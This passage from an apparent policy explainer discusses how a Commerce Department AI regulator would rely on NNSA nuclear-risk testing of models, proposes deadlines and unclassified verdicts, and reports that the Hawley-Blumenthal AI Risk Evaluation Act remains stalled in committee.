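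A regulator in the Commerce Department would still need NNSA's help with nuclear questions. It could not use NNSA's advice to block a model's release if the advice arrived after the release, or if the regulator's staff lacked the clearances to read it. A law could address both problems by setting a deadline for NNSA's tests and requiring an unclassified verdict that the regulator can act on.

None of the four proposals is law. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported White House warnings that regulation could hold back innovation and competition with China. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no action since.
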